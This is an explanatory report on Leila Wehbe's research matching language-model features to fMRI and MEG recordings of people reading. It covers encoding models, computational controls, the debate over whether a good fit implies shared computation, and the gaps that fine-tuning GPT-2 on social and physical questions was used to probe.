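# Leila Wehbe on what the match between language models and brain activity shows

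## How Wehbe began comparing language models with brains

Leila Wehbe is a machine learning researcher and cognitive neuroscientist who studies how the brain represents the meaning of what people read, hear and see. She studied electrical engineering at the American University of Beirut and earned a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University under Tom Mitchell. She was then a postdoctoral researcher with Jack Gallant at Berkeley before returning to Carnegie Mellon as a professor. In summer 2026 she moved to Stanford University, where she is associate professor of biomedical data science and of neurology and neurological sciences, according to the Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science's *Bridging cognitive neuroscience and AI*.

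Much of her work compares people with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words from the words around them. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person reads a story, run the same story through a network, and test how well they can predict the recording from the numbers inside the network. They call a good match "alignment", a different sense from the word's better-known use in AI research, where it refers to the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

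Researchers cannot use animals in place of people to study language, and surgeons rarely have reason to place electrodes in a human brain, so Wehbe uses two methods that record from outside the head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons are active. It gives a separate signal for each voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres across, but the response takes a few seconds to peak, as Wehbe explained to Rashid (2019) in *Wehbe Works Machine Learning Magic To Understand How We Think*. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce when they fire at the same time. It measures timing to the millisecond but locates the activity only roughly. People read about three words a second, so an fMRI signal combines the responses to several words, while MEG can track brain activity during a single word.

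The link between text and recording is a fitted function called the encoding model. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (Jain, Vo and colleagues, 2024), a review that Wehbe co-wrote, gives its general form. A unit of the brain, such as a voxel, responds to a text S with activity f(S), where f is unknown. The researcher turns the text into a set of numerical features, L(S), and then fits a linear function g, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features, so that g(L(S)) comes as close as possible to the recorded activity. The choice of L is the scientific guess about what the brain responds to. The model then has to predict activity for text not used in the fitting, because a function with hundreds of weights can match almost any recording used to set them.

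Abdou (2022), in *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*, traces this approach to a 2008 study in which Mitchell and co-workers predicted fMRI responses to single concrete nouns from statistics of which words occur together. Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions*, extended it from nouns to a story. Eight people read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in an fMRI scanner, and the team described each word with 195 features, including its length, its part of speech, aspects of its meaning, and which character was acting or feeling something. Using these features, a model correctly identified which of two unseen 40-second passages the group was reading in 74% of tests, compared with 50% for guessing. In a 2017 interview, O'Reilly's *Leila Wehbe*, Wehbe recalled that the literature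 had led her to expect a left-sided language system, but that with whole stories she found larger regions on both sides of the brain.

### The argument from parallel parts

People had to devise most of those 195 features, but a language model learns its own. Wehbe used these learned features in a second study of the same chapter, with Mitchell, Ashish Vaswani and Kevin Knight. Abdou counts their paper, *Aligning context-based statistical models of language with brain activity during reading* (2014), among the earliest comparisons of a recurrent neural network with the brain activity of people reading a story.

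Wehbe and her co-authors drew on earlier brain research to describe how people read a story word by word. In their account, a reader who has reached "Harry had" already holds some representation of the story so far. When the next word, "never", appears, the reader retrieves its properties from memory and then fits it into the story, which takes more effort the less expected the word is. The evidence for that last step was a brain response called the N400, which peaks around 400 milliseconds after a word appears. In 2013, Stefan Frank and co-workers showed that the N400 grows with a word's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is in its context according to a language model.

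The language models of the time had a counterpart to each of these. Before "never" arrives, the network has a context vector, a list of numbers that summarises the words so far. The word itself has an embedding, another list of numbers, which is fixed after training. The network also assigns "never" a probability given the context. Wehbe and colleagues called the mental and computational items "analogous". They also guessed that brain activity before the reader understands a word should relate mostly to the earlier context, and that the reader then understands the word and integrates it, after which the context is updated.

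One of their three networks was recurrent, meaning that its own previous state is part of its input. Its update rule fits on a line:

s(t) = φ(Dw(t) + Ws(t−1))

Here w(t) represents the current word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the matrix D picks out the column of D that serves as the word's embedding. The term s(t−1) is the context vector from the previous step, which has 250 numbers in this study. The network multiplies it by the matrix W, which mixes and reweights those numbers, and adds the result to the embedding. The sigmoid function φ, equal to 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1, giving the new context vector s(t). The network uses s(t) to compute probabilities for the next word, then feeds it back in as the old context one step later, so a trace of every earlier word can in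 principle survive. Training adjusts the matrices until the words that actually come next tend to receive high probabilities.

The other two networks have no such loop. The 3-gram network uses only the two preceding words, and the 5-gram network only the preceding four. Each computes its context vector anew from the embeddings of those words, so earlier words can't affect it.

### Three readers and 5,176 words

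Wehbe and her colleagues trained all three networks on about 67.5 million words of Harry Potter fan fiction, then ran them on chapter 9. For every word, they recorded each network's context vector just before the word, its embedding of the word, and the probability it gave the word, which made nine feature sets in total.

Three people who knew the Harry Potter books or films read the same chapter in an MEG machine. In *Harry Potter reveals secrets of the brain*, a Science News Explores article about the fMRI study, Wehbe said the team chose the series because so many people know its characters and world. Each person read the chapter once, in four blocks of about 11 minutes. Its 5,176 words appeared one at a time in the centre of a screen, for half a second each. The machine's 306 sensors sampled the magnetic field a thousand times a second. The researchers averaged each sensor's signal over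 100-millisecond steps, which gave five values per sensor, or 1,530 for each word.

They used ridge regression to connect the features to the recordings. The MEG data form a table M, with one row per word and one column per measurement, and the features form a table F, also with one row per word. The aim is to find weights β that make Fβ as close as possible to M. Ordinary regression minimises only the squared error, so with many features and noisy data it readily fits the noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so that a weight grows large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. They used the data to choose λ separately for each of the 1,530 measurements. They cut the chapter into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also dropped the five words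 on either side of the test part, because neighbouring words share much of their context.

To test the model, Wehbe and colleagues had it predict the MEG signal for each of two possible words, then chose the word whose prediction was closer to an unseen recording. Accuracy for single words peaked at only about 60%, where guessing gives 50%, so they pooled the words into sets of 20. They drew one set at random from the test part, then a second in which each word had as many letters as its counterpart in the first, which removed word length as an easy visual clue. They then used the model to choose which set went with the recording, and repeated this 300 times for every test part.

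The accuracies below are for sets of 20 words, and pooling words in this way raises accuracy. Someone who is right about each word 60% of the time, and who takes a majority vote over 20 independent words, will be right about 81% of the time. None of the accuracies means that the researchers could tell which word a person was looking at.

To estimate chance accuracy, the authors shifted the features along the chapter by 2,000 words or more and repeated the analysis. The shifted features keep their pattern from word to word but no longer match the words on the screen, so any remaining accuracy is due to chance. This is a stricter comparison than shuffling the words, which would also destroy the pattern.

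### What the recordings matched, and when

When the analysis used every sensor and the whole half second, all nine feature sets beat chance. Context vectors did best, followed by embeddings and then word probabilities. Wehbe and her coauthors warned against reading much into the probabilities' last place, because a probability is one number and the other two features are long lists of numbers.

The 3-gram network's context vector already gave an accuracy of 0.70 in the first 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, when the word's image had barely reached the visual cortex. That accuracy cannot reflect a response to the new word's meaning, and Wehbe and her colleagues took it as a sign that the brain is still processing the context of the story. But the vector covers only two words, or one second of reading at this pace, so the result shows only that the signal carries traces of those two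 words, not of the whole story. A later MEG analysis supports this narrower reading. In her MIT talk *Characterizing complex meaning in the human brain*, Wehbe (2023) reported that a context vector stopped predicting MEG activity altogether once she and her colleagues had removed the information it shared with the current word and the one before.

Embeddings, by contrast, became more useful as the word stayed on the screen, were most useful at 300–400 milliseconds, and then became less useful, roughly as one would expect if the reader were gradually taking in the word's meaning. Word probability was most useful later still. Wehbe and colleagues took this to suggest that the brain was by then integrating the word, since it responded differently to predictable and unpredictable words. When they widened the window to cover the words before and after, the accuracy of the context vector rose until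 the new word appeared and then fell, as the context it described went out of date. The curves for the three readers looked much alike, which is somewhat reassuring given the small sample.

The locations of the peaks also fitted the order in which information about a written word is thought to travel through the brain. Accuracy with the recurrent network's embeddings peaked very early at the back of the head, over the visual cortex, later over the temporal lobes at the sides, and later still at the front. Probability became useful after the embeddings did, especially over the left temporal cortex, where other laboratories report the N400. This agreement with earlier, controlled experiments is probably the best evidence in the paper, because nothing in the networks' training could have produced it. However, the visual cortex is analysing shapes and letters at that early stage, so an embedding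 may well predict its activity because it correlates with how the word looks, not because it captures what the word means.

Brain recordings from three people also helped Wehbe and her colleagues find a bug in their own code. They had expected the accuracy of the recurrent network's context vector to keep rising until the word it belonged to appeared. At one point, however, accuracy peaked two words before that word and was already falling during the word immediately before it. They checked their code, found that it returned a delayed value of the vector, and corrected it. They wrote that this "hints if not proves" that brain data could help to assess language models, an idea Wehbe later pursued with transformers, the network type behind current models. The evidence is modest. It shows that the match is precise enough in time to reveal a feature in the wrong position, and the fault could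 be confirmed in the code. A fault in what the network had learned, rather than in when its output arrived, would be much harder to catch this way.

### Which part was analogy

Wehbe and colleagues conceded that they could make no "clear cut causal claims", because they had not controlled the variables in the text. A classical experiment would show readers the same sentence with an expected and an unexpected ending and keep everything else equal. In a novel, an improbable word is usually also rare, and it is more likely to be a noun than a word like "of" or "the". They matched word length but left everything else as Rowling wrote it. If a patch of cortex responds to rare words, word probability will predict its activity even if no integration happens there. Jain and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off of using natural text. It offers a wide range of language, and researchers can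 use the same recordings for many questions, but it has little statistical power for any particular hypothesis, and researchers have to deal with the confounds in the analysis.

The experiment tested whether each of three kinds of number predicts MEG activity on unseen words, and at what times and places. All three do, well above chance. The analogy that suggested where to look treats a context vector as the counterpart of a reader's grasp of the story, and an embedding as the counterpart of a word's meaning in memory. The results are consistent with this analogy, and the order of the peaks gives it some support, but whether good prediction can ever establish that a network and a brain compute in the same way is a separate question.

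The regression used the vectors the networks produced but no information about how they produced them, so it did not test the update rule itself. The recurrent network, which carries a running state through the whole chapter, did slightly better on context than the 3-gram network, which uses only the previous two words each time, but overall all three networks had similar accuracies. If networks that build context so differently match the recordings about equally well, the match doesn't show how a reader builds it.

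## Does good prediction mean shared computation?

A good prediction of brain activity could support any of four claims, some much stronger than others. The weakest is shared information, meaning that the recording and the network's numbers both vary with some property of the text, such as word length or topic. Shared statistics would also mean that the reader and the network have learned the same regularities of the language, for instance that "pepper" tends to follow "salt and". A shared objective would mean that the brain's language system, like the network, works to predict upcoming words. Shared operations would mean that the brain gets from one state to the next by steps like the network's. This division is this report's, not Wehbe's, and it helps because people often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it supported another.

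### What a linear fit can establish

In her 2023 MIT talk, Wehbe said that when researchers find a strong relationship between a network layer and a brain area, "it's still unclear what that tells you". Engineers built these networks without linguistic theory, and she called this a double-edged sword because the networks are very good at what they do but very hard to interpret. If hand-made grammar features predict a voxel, researchers can conclude that the voxel represents grammar or something related to it. The features in a learned vector aren't labelled in this way, so it is harder to tell what a voxel they predict represents. She also thought that non-invasive recordings mostly let researchers find out where, when and what the brain represents, but not really how it computes it.

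The fit reveals little about operations because different features can give the same prediction. The encoding model's prediction is Fβ, the features times their weights. Multiplying the features by any invertible matrix A mixes them into a different set of numbers, FA, but the weights A⁻¹β then give the same prediction, because (FA)(A⁻¹β) = Fβ. If A is a rotation, the ridge penalty also stays the same, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. Two networks whose individual units do quite different things can therefore get identical scores. In the talk, Wehbe raised a version of this worry as the pessimistic answer to whether researchers can learn the brain's representations from brain data.

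Jain and colleagues, including Wehbe, argue in a 2024 review that networks with different training objectives can arrive at similar representations. If a network trained for some task predicts a brain area well, the conclusion that the area has something in common with that task is therefore on "shaky ground". Suppose that one network learns to translate and another to predict words, and that both come to distinguish nouns from verbs. If a brain area responds to that distinction, both networks will predict its activity, and the fit can't show which objective the area has, if it has either. Jain and colleagues describe the field as at something of an impasse, since the models predict brain responses extremely well and nobody is sure why.

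### Taking the words out of the context

Wehbe's remedy is the computational control, a term she coined with her former student Mariya Toneva. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to natural language, and afterwards remove a confound from the features by calculation. In the main example, *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition* (2022), Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe wanted to know where the brain keeps meaning that arises only when words combine, which they call supra-word meaning. For instance, someone who reads "Mary finished the apple" understands that Mary ate it, although the word "eating" never appears.

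A context vector should contain some of it, but the vector also contains a lot about the individual words. It even resembles the embedding of the next word, because the network learned to anticipate that word. If the vector predicts a voxel, the voxel may be responding to single words and nothing more. Toneva and her co-authors therefore fitted a linear map G from the word embeddings w to the context vector c, and kept only what the map could not account for:

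residual = c − G(w)

As a small example, suppose each word has a single number w and each context a single number c. At four moments in a story, w is 1, 2, 3, 4 and c is 2, 5, 7, 8. The best-fitting line for predicting c from w is 0.5 + 2w, which gives 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, so the residuals are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A voxel whose activity tracks w but does not depend on context would still correlate with c at about 0.98, which would look like strong evidence that it represents context, but its correlation with the residuals would be 0.

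In the study, c came from ELMo, a recurrent network, and summarised the text up to the previous word. The map G used the embeddings of 25 consecutive words, ending with the current one. The researchers used the residual to predict the brain activity of nine people who read the Harry Potter chapter in an fMRI scanner and eight who read it in an MEG machine.

Before the control, the context vector predicted fMRI activity in every language region they examined. Afterward, its predictions remained significant only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes, on both sides of the brain. The same two regions were also significant in recordings of six people watching the film *Hidden Figures*, where the features came from the film's speech. Two further regions barely reached significance in the film data. When the team replaced ELMo with GPT-2, a transformer, both temporal regions stayed significant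 and two others became significant, so the temporal lobes are the stable part of the result. Neuroscientists have mostly thought that the posterior temporal lobe holds the meanings of single words, but Toneva and colleagues conclude that it also holds combined meaning.

This finding shows that activity in these regions and the context vector share information that no weighted sum of the word embeddings supplies. How the brain produces this information, and for what purpose, remains an open question.

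A linear control can also leave information about single words in the residual. In the four-point example, the residual happens to equal 0.625 − 0.5(w − 2.5)², which depends on w alone. A voxel that responded most to middling values of w would correlate perfectly with this "context" residual without responding to context. Wehbe and her coauthors acknowledge this limitation: some of ELMo's numbers could be non-linear functions of a single input word, and their procedure might not remove them.

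The journal's referees also questioned whether the residual captures supra-word meaning, in reports published in Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information* (2022). The computational linguist Katrin Erk pointed out that the manuscript used one term for both a vector obtained by subtraction and the implied meaning that linguists study, though nobody had shown that the vector was a model of that meaning. Wehbe and her co-authors renamed the vector a "supra-word embedding", which satisfied Erk. They also explained that listing the vector's contents would not settle the matter, because the list might include properties X, Y and Z while the brain responds to a fourth property that nobody measured. As a next step, they suggested subtracting labelled properties from the residual in different combinations to see when the prediction fails.

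### Why MEG found nothing

The full context vector predicted fMRI and MEG about equally well, but the residual predicted no MEG sensor at any moment. Toneva and colleagues suggest that the brain might hold a composed meaning without the synchronised firing, mostly of pyramidal cells, that MEG detects. Unsynchronised firing, for instance, would use enough energy to change blood oxygen but produce no clear magnetic field. On this view, MEG detects the process of fitting a new word into the context but not the meaning that the reader then maintains.

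One referee objected that the authors were drawing far-reaching conclusions from a null result in eight people. The authors repeated the analysis with GPT-2, and again with one person who had listened to 70 minutes of spoken stories, and the result was still null. More usefully, they compared the two methods directly and found that the residual of the context predicted fMRI significantly better than MEG, while the residual of the current word predicted MEG significantly better than fMRI. The difference between the methods therefore doesn't rest only on one result passing a significance threshold and another missing it.

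The explanation in terms of cells is much less secure, because the fMRI and MEG analyses differ in more than physiology. For fMRI, the team averaged the features over two seconds of text, about four words, and predicted each image from the preceding eight seconds. For MEG, they predicted 25-millisecond slices of the recording from the vector for one word. A weak signal that lasts for several seconds would be easier to find in the fMRI analysis, whatever cells produced it. The team also considers whether supra-word meaning is too spread out for MEG's coarse spatial resolution. They think this is unlikely, because the residual predicts 5–10% of cortical voxels, and these lie in folds of the cortex where MEG is sensitive. They acknowledge that the null MEG result could be a false negative and call for studies with more people. In the talk, Wehbe said only that synchronised firing is "probably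 not" how the brain represents this meaning, and no measurement in the study tests that directly.

### The case for a shared objective

Other researchers have drawn much stronger conclusions from brain prediction. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models on fMRI of people reading short passages, fMRI of people listening to stories, and recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people read sentences. The best model, the transformer GPT2-XL, came close to 100% of the "noise ceiling" in both reading data sets and reached 32% for the stories. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that the noise in a recording allows. It was only 0.32 in the most reliable of the three data sets, so even a model that reaches 100% is far from predicting everything the brain does.

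Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may both be optimising for prediction, because the models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the brain, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, showed no such relation. They also found that an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, reached about 51% of the ceiling. They took this as a sign that the transformer's architecture itself matters, which would be a step towards showing that brains and networks share operations.

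Comparing many models is a better test than interpreting one, and it partly answers the objection in Wehbe's review. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the team used existing models, which differed in size, architecture and training data as well as in how well they predicted words.

Ariel Goldstein and co-workers made a second argument, based on timing, in a 2022 paper whose title refers to "shared computational principles". As Antonello (2026) describes in *Language Models*, people listened to a story, and the embedding of a word predicted their brain activity from well before they heard that word. If the brain already has information about the next word, it seems natural to conclude that the brain has predicted it.

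The match has also survived some newer checks. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found it again after reducing the number of dimensions and with different measures of similarity, and only for models trained on human language. It is therefore hard to argue that any sufficiently long list of numbers would match brain activity. But models trained on human language have also learned its statistics, so the finding doesn't favour a shared objective over shared statistics.

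### How much simple features explain

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Schrimpf's three data sets. Idan Blank is an author of both papers. Earlier studies of these data had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could land in both. This can raise a model's score because fMRI responses recorded close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The team built a model that had no information about language and only gave each passage its own smooth pattern over time. With shuffled data, it beat GPT2-XL in both passage-reading experiments.

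They then kept each passage whole and tested which simple features could replace GPT2-XL. For the untrained version, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for nearly all the variance it explained, so these data no longer support the transformer's architecture. For the trained version, the same two features accounted for 39% of the variance it explained in one experiment and 61% in the other. Adding static word embeddings raised this to 81% and 90%, and adding word senses and sentence structure raised it to 90% and 98%. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82%. In the story data, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity no better than chance.

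Static embeddings carry the meanings of words, so they are not a trivial feature. Feghhi and colleagues show that, in the passage data, which words are present explains most of the match, leaving relatively little to be explained by what a network does with them in context.

The same group widened the check in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). With properly separated data, two of Schrimpf's main results effectively disappeared: the advantage of next-word predictors over models that fill in a missing word, and the correlation between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues also found that position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did on these data sets, though they say many studies in the field avoid such pitfalls.

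Samuel Nastase, who has worked with Goldstein, accepted the correction but warned against extending it too far. In *Open reviews* (2025), he notes that the three data sets are small and unusual, and that most of the studies he checked, including Goldstein's, had separated their data properly. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found the correlation with skill at predicting the next word in about 100 people using fMRI and 95 using MEG. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth had also found it in people who each heard five hours of stories.

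The correlation is therefore probably real, and the harder dispute is over what causes it. Antonello and Huth (2024) call their alternative explanation "feature discovery". To predict words well, a network has to discover many useful features of language, and the brain may use the same features for other purposes. Better predictors would then match the brain better even if the brain were not predicting anything. This argument is close to the one in the review that Huth wrote with Wehbe, and it would hold even if every data set were clean.

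Some of the newest work suggests that the match reflects learned statistics. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compares seven models with fMRI from 112 speakers of English, Chinese and French. LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have matching architectures, but Baichuan2 was trained mostly on Chinese text, and this reversed the pattern of alignment across the languages. The difference in training text therefore changed how two models with much the same operations matched the brain. Another three-language study, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), finds that the match is widespread. However, a model's surprisal does not reproduce how the match varies from layer to layer, although one might expect it to if prediction were the main cause.

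Goldstein's timing argument faces a related problem. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in fixed word embeddings and the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so a representation of "Statue of" already contains a good deal of information about "Liberty". A brain that represented only the present word could therefore appear to anticipate the next one. The brain may still make predictions, but this method can't demonstrate them. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the early signal does not reflect advance activation of the coming word, although eLife's editors judged their evidence incomplete.

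Antonello adds that subtracting the shared part of neighbouring words, as some researchers had done, does not solve the problem. Toneva and Wehbe used subtraction to answer a different question, but the warning about leftover dependence applies to their residual too.

### Wehbe between the camps

Wehbe has never treated the match as an illusion. In 2014 she based her argument on parts of networks that have parallels in readers, and in 2023 she still called language models a very promising source of features. The 2024 review says that their success in predicting human reading times and errors suggests "some isomorphism" with human language processing. However, she is closer to the sceptics on what brain prediction alone can prove. Feghhi and colleagues, who are among those sceptics, took their procedure of starting with simple features and gradually adding complex ones partly from a 2021 paper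 by Aniketh Reddy and Wehbe.

Feghhi's team found that context explained little of the match once they had accounted for position and individual words, whereas Toneva and Wehbe found that context still predicted activity in the temporal lobes after they had removed the words. These findings can both be true, because Feghhi's team measured what share of a model's success simple features could explain, while Toneva and Wehbe tested whether the remainder predicted anything at all. The recordings also differed. Feghhi's team used short, separate passages, and Toneva and Wehbe used a long chapter or a whole film. Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in data sets with more recording per person.

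## Where language models and brains differ

A network that closely resembled the brain would predict brain activity well, so poor prediction is evidence against a resemblance, though good prediction doesn't prove one. Jain and colleagues take this point from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. It is a reason to examine where an encoding model fails, because the brain may represent something there that the language model lacks.

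In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024), Wehbe and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used regression to predict MEG recordings from a language model, then asked what the worst-predicted sentences had in common. They acknowledge that this method can find information that is in the recording but missing from the model, but not the reverse. If the model stored how often each word appears in legal contracts and the brain did not, the regression would give those numbers weights near zero, and the errors would change little.

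A large error can also come from noise in the recording, or from information that the network holds in a form no weighted sum can extract. To reduce the noise, the team predicted each Harry Potter reader's recording from the other readers' recordings and averaged the results, which keeps mainly what the readers have in common. This averaging does not help with information that weighted sums cannot extract.

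### The worst-predicted sentences

The team used two sets of brain recordings. In one, eight people read chapter 9 of a Harry Potter book and four read chapter 10. In the other, one person listened to 11,626 words of personal stories from The Moth, a storytelling organisation, and heard each story at least twice. For every word, the researchers gave the transformer GPT-2 XL that word and the 19 before it, then took the output of its seventh layer, which predicted the Harry Potter recordings best.

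They averaged the squared prediction error over each sentence and compared the 100 worst-predicted sentences with 100 well-predicted ones. The differences are hard to spot by eye, so they gave samples of both to another language model, GPT-3, and used it to generate descriptions that fitted the badly predicted sentences better. They then used a third model, FLAN-T5-XXL, to test whether each description was true of sentences held back from GPT-3. A description's "validity" is the difference in FLAN-T5-XXL's certainty between the two sets, which is zero if the description fits both equally well.

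For the Harry Potter chapters, most of the top ten descriptions concerned emotion or conflict, and one concerned characters interacting with their environment. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL falls short in social and emotional understanding and in physical common sense, meaning knowledge of how everyday objects behave. They repeated the search with the network's last layer, with the Moth stories, and with Llama-2 7B, a newer and larger model.

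| Text and network | Top-ranked description of the badly predicted sentences | Descriptions in the top ten with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GPT-2 XL, layer 7 | High emotional intensity, tied with complex grammar | 8 |
| Harry Potter, GPT-2 XL, last layer | Unusual settings or creatures | 0 |
| Moth stories, GPT-2 XL | Fiction or exaggeration | 1 |
| Harry Potter, Llama-2 7B | Action or movement | 4 |

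The evidence for the social gap is fairly good in the Harry Potter data but weak in the Moth data, where "emotional or dramatic language" ranked second with a p-value of 0.09. The only description there with a p-value below 0.05 was about fiction or exaggeration. The physical gap has less support from GPT-2 XL, since the description about interacting with the environment had a p-value of 0.059. Complex grammar tied for first place with a p-value of 0.015. The ranking, taken at face value, would make grammar a third gap, but Zhou and colleagues did not pursue it.

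Another problem is that the prompt asking GPT-3 for descriptions explained that language models and people respond differently to one group of sentences. One of GPT-3's proposals was that these sentences are emotionally charged, "making it challenging for language models to accurately interpret" their tone. The sentences themselves couldn't have shown that language models find this difficult, so GPT-3 was probably drawing on what people have written about language models. The later check by FLAN-T5 can reject false descriptions but can't add true ones that GPT-3 never proposed.

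The error measure could also make the model look worse on emotional sentences. If a sensor's response to a word is 2 and the model predicts 1, the squared error is 1. If the response is 4 and the model predicts 2, the squared error is 4, although the model has again predicted half the response. Words can therefore rank among the worst predicted just because they provoke a stronger response.

Ten people also checked the descriptions in 1,400 trials, 500 of them done by one person. In each trial they saw a description from either the top ten or the bottom ten, with one badly predicted and one well-predicted sentence, and either chose the sentence it fitted better or answered "equally true". With the top descriptions, they chose the badly predicted sentence 53% of the time and the well-predicted one 30% of the time. With the bottom descriptions, the figures were 49% and 28%. The answers differed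 significantly between the two sets of descriptions (p = 0.024), but mostly because people answered "equally true" more often for the bottom ones. This is weak support, since even the descriptions that the procedure had ranked last seemed to fit the badly predicted sentences better.

### Teaching GPT-2 about feelings and objects

If GPT-2 XL predicts these sentences badly because it lacks certain knowledge, teaching it that knowledge should help. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The data contained no brain recordings, which Wehbe has used for fine-tuning in other work. They trained one copy on Social IQa, a set of about 33,000 questions on people's feelings and reactions, such as how someone would feel after bursting into tears at work. They trained another on PIQA, a set of about 16,000 questions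 on everyday physical tasks, such as what to do with butter once it has boiled.

Both copies then predicted the Harry Potter recordings better than the original, but only for part of the time after a word appeared. The social copy did better at most sensors from about 50 to 300 milliseconds, and the physical copy at almost all sensors from 50 to 275 milliseconds. Outside that window the physical copy did worse than the original at almost all sensors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gain may be specific to language comprehension, because it falls in the period when the brain processes the word. Fine-tuning may also have replaced some information that the recordings reflect at other times, such as information about neighbouring words.

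A more specific test gives better evidence. Three raters marked the social and physical words in chapter 9. The social copy's errors fell more for social words than for other words at 200–275 milliseconds, and the physical copy's fell more for physical words at 150–225 milliseconds. The social copy showed no such advantage for physical words. A general improvement would not produce this pattern. But the raters counted any word for a tangible thing as physical, including characters in the story. The physical copy's result is therefore about concrete nouns, and someone can know what an object such as a broomstick is without knowing how it behaves in a collision.

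Better next-word prediction doesn't explain the gain either. When the team trained all three networks further on the rest of the book, the two fine-tuned copies had slightly higher prediction losses (0.115 and 0.100) than the original (0.088), meaning they predicted slightly worse. The paper doesn't include a copy fine-tuned on questions about an unrelated subject, so it is hard to say how much of the overall gain would have come from any training on multiple-choice questions.

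Zhou and colleagues point out that all the texts were stories. A novel about schoolchildren has plenty of quarrels and flying lessons but very little legal argument or arithmetic, for example, so the method could hardly have found differences between language models and brains in those areas.

### Whether newer models close the gaps

At least one of GPT-2 XL's gaps may exist because the model is old; OpenAI released it in 2019. In the analysis with Llama-2, the social and emotional descriptions disappeared from the top ten, while actions, objects and places remained. Zhou and colleagues take this as a hint that Llama-2 has a better grasp of social situations. Behavioural tests also support this idea. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4, itself now an old model, matched adults at following nested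 beliefs such as "I think that you believe that she knows". However, correct answers do not show that the network's internal states resemble a brain's.

A study comparing a newer model with brain data gives some support. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) broke the internal states of Gemma 2 into thousands of features, many of which a person can label by looking at the text that activates them most. They used these features to predict the fMRI responses of eight people listening to 200 sentences. Features for people and for emotional talk were among those that often helped, and one previously unexplained group of voxels responded to content about people. So a text-trained model does contain social features that match brain activity. But recognizing that a sentence is about people is much less than working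 out how they feel, and the study didn't measure what the model misses.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, offer a different account of the gaps. They followed eight models of different sizes through training and compared them with the brain's language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. The match rose steeply until the models had trained on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then levelled off for the rest of the 300 billion tokens of training. Over training, the match tracked scores on grammar tests more closely than scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as Social IQa and PIQA. The models kept improving on the knowledge tests after the match had stopped rising.

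This seems to conflict with the fine-tuning result, where training on the same two sets of questions did improve the match. The results may differ because the researchers looked at different parts of the brain. MEG sensors surround the whole head, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues concentrated on the language network. They suggest that other systems, such as the regions people use to reason about other minds, may handle the social and physical side of a story, and they call for comparing models with those systems too. If they are right, a model could match the language network almost perfectly and still lack much of what a reader takes from a novel.

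Training networks on pictures as well as text is an obvious way to improve their physical knowledge, but the results are mixed. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared how well six vision-language models and text-only models matched fMRI responses to 180 concepts. The vision-language models matched the brain better, even when people had read the concept word in a sentence with no picture. But only some of them, such as LXMERT and IDEFICS2, did so because they had learned more human-like concepts in training, and older designs did better than the more powerful models that generate text. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, had instead found that text-only models did better with isolated nouns, even concrete ones.

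In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues used the same recordings as the 2026 study, but looked at regions that respond to a concept in the same way whether it appears as a picture or in words. When given only text, vision-language models matched activity in these regions about as well as their text-only counterparts did, and the match improved when the comparison included pictures. Text alone also seems to carry a good deal of information about the visible world. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), language-model embeddings of picture captions predicted activity in higher visual areas while people looked at the pictures.

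The social gap therefore looks smaller than it did in GPT-2 XL, but the physical gap is unsettled. Concepts such as "bird" are a poor test of physical common sense, and none of these newer studies repeats the search for the worst-predicted sentences.

### Experiments on a simulated brain

Such gaps matter more when researchers use a model in place of a brain. Jain and colleagues recommend doing so, within limits, in their 2024 review, on which Wehbe had a supporting role. In this method, which they call in silico experimentation, researchers fit an encoding model to brain recordings of people hearing natural stories. They can then test a hypothesis without new scans by writing new text, running it through the language model, and analysing the brain responses that the encoding model predicts.

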